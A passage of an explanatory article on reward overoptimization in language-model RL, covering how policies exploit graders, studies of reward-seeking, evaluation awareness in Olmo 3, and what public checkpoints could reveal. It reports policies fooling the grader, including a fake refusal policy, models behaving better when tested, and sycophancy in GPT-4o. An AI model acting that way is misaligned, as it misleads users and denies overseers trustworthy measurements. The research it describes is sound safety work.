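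Production systems also have to satisfy people, and the few human experiments haven't confirmed the formulas' coefficients at the distances where quality peaks. Some of the harm from the GPT-4o update came from how people used the model over time, which a gold reward that scores single responses would have missed even with careful human judges.

### Policies that reason about the grader

Gao and colleagues' warning about policies that can manipulate the proxy matters most for production models. A deliberate exploit could break the formulas without taking the policy far from its reference policy. Suppose the reference policy uses a particular trick in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and training raises this to half of all responses while leaving the relative frequencies of the rest unchanged. This adds only 2.8 nats of KL divergence. With the invented RL coefficients, the formula predicts a gain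 of 1.3 at that distance, well before the peak, although half of the responses would be attempts to fool the grader. A smooth curve fitted to weaker policies would not predict such a jump. Liu and colleagues saw a similar jump when their policies discovered the fake refusal policy, and the gold judge's score rose sharply after hundreds of slow steps.

Researchers have begun to test whether RL makes models care about the grader itself. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves the same as one pursuing the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the right behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, an Apollo and OpenAI post on the same work, give the example of an agent that learned to run right instead of seeking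 a coin, because the coin always lay at the right end of the level. To tell the two motives apart, the researchers took versions of a model with different amounts of RL and trained them on synthetic documents that put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of another authority, such as users or the law. They tracked whom each version tried to please. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, as part of a training course, and did not replicate the effect of RL on reward-seeking. A negative result on one model doesn't refute the original, because the amount and kind of RL may matter, but it is a reason not to assume that RL always produces reward-seeking. Both studies looked at RL with verifiable rewards, where answers can be checked, so they leave open whether training on a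 learned reward has the same effect.

A policy that recognizes when it is being tested could also make the gold reward misleading, even if it isn't seeking reward. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work showing that newer open models more often say they are being evaluated, and that this inflates their measured safety. If a policy behaves better in tests than with users, its gold reward can keep rising after its quality in use has started to fall. Anyone who extrapolates from a gold curve assumes that this difference in behavior stays small.

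### What public data can settle

The Olmo models come closest to providing the data researchers need. Ai2 released the whole process behind *Olmo 3* (2025), traceable back to the training data, so researchers can compare versions from every stage. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compared how often these versions mentioned evaluations. Mentions were rare during pretraining, increased substantially when the model learned from example responses, collapsed under DPO and increased again during RL. Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of RL on the same data, mentioned evaluations roughly twice as often as Olmo 3.

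Comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 is close to the right design for studying overoptimization, because the models differ only in how long RL continued. But Ai2 built that RL stage around verifiable rewards, so the checkpoints are poor evidence for the overoptimization curve of a learned reward, though they can show how behavior changes over a long run.

Open preference training also helps trace causes. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire used Ai2's open training process to predict behavior changes, trace unwanted habits to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to do something similar for RL by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such methods might show how much of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update came from the thumbs signal and how much from the other changes.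 Without the data, outsiders can't check OpenAI's early assessment, which is the best available evidence.

To locate a peak in a production run, researchers would need several saved checkpoints, the proxy reward and KL divergence of each, and ratings from people who did not supply the training labels. At the price Dubois and colleagues paid, comparing two checkpoints precisely enough to detect a drop like the one in Gans's example would cost about $3,400. Careful experts would cost far more, but a developer that trains such models could afford them. For everyone else, getting access to the checkpoints is harder than paying for ratings, and Lambert warns that research on frontier training is quickly becoming less accessible as it requires more resources.

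Without these data, people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether production runs usually stop before the peak, or whether better reward models have moved the peak too far out for them to reach. They also cannot estimate how often learned rewards go wrong by counting public failures. The problem with the GPT-4o update became public because users noticed it within days. A developer that catches the same problem before release may never mention it, and even the developer may miss a small loss of quality that users happen to like.
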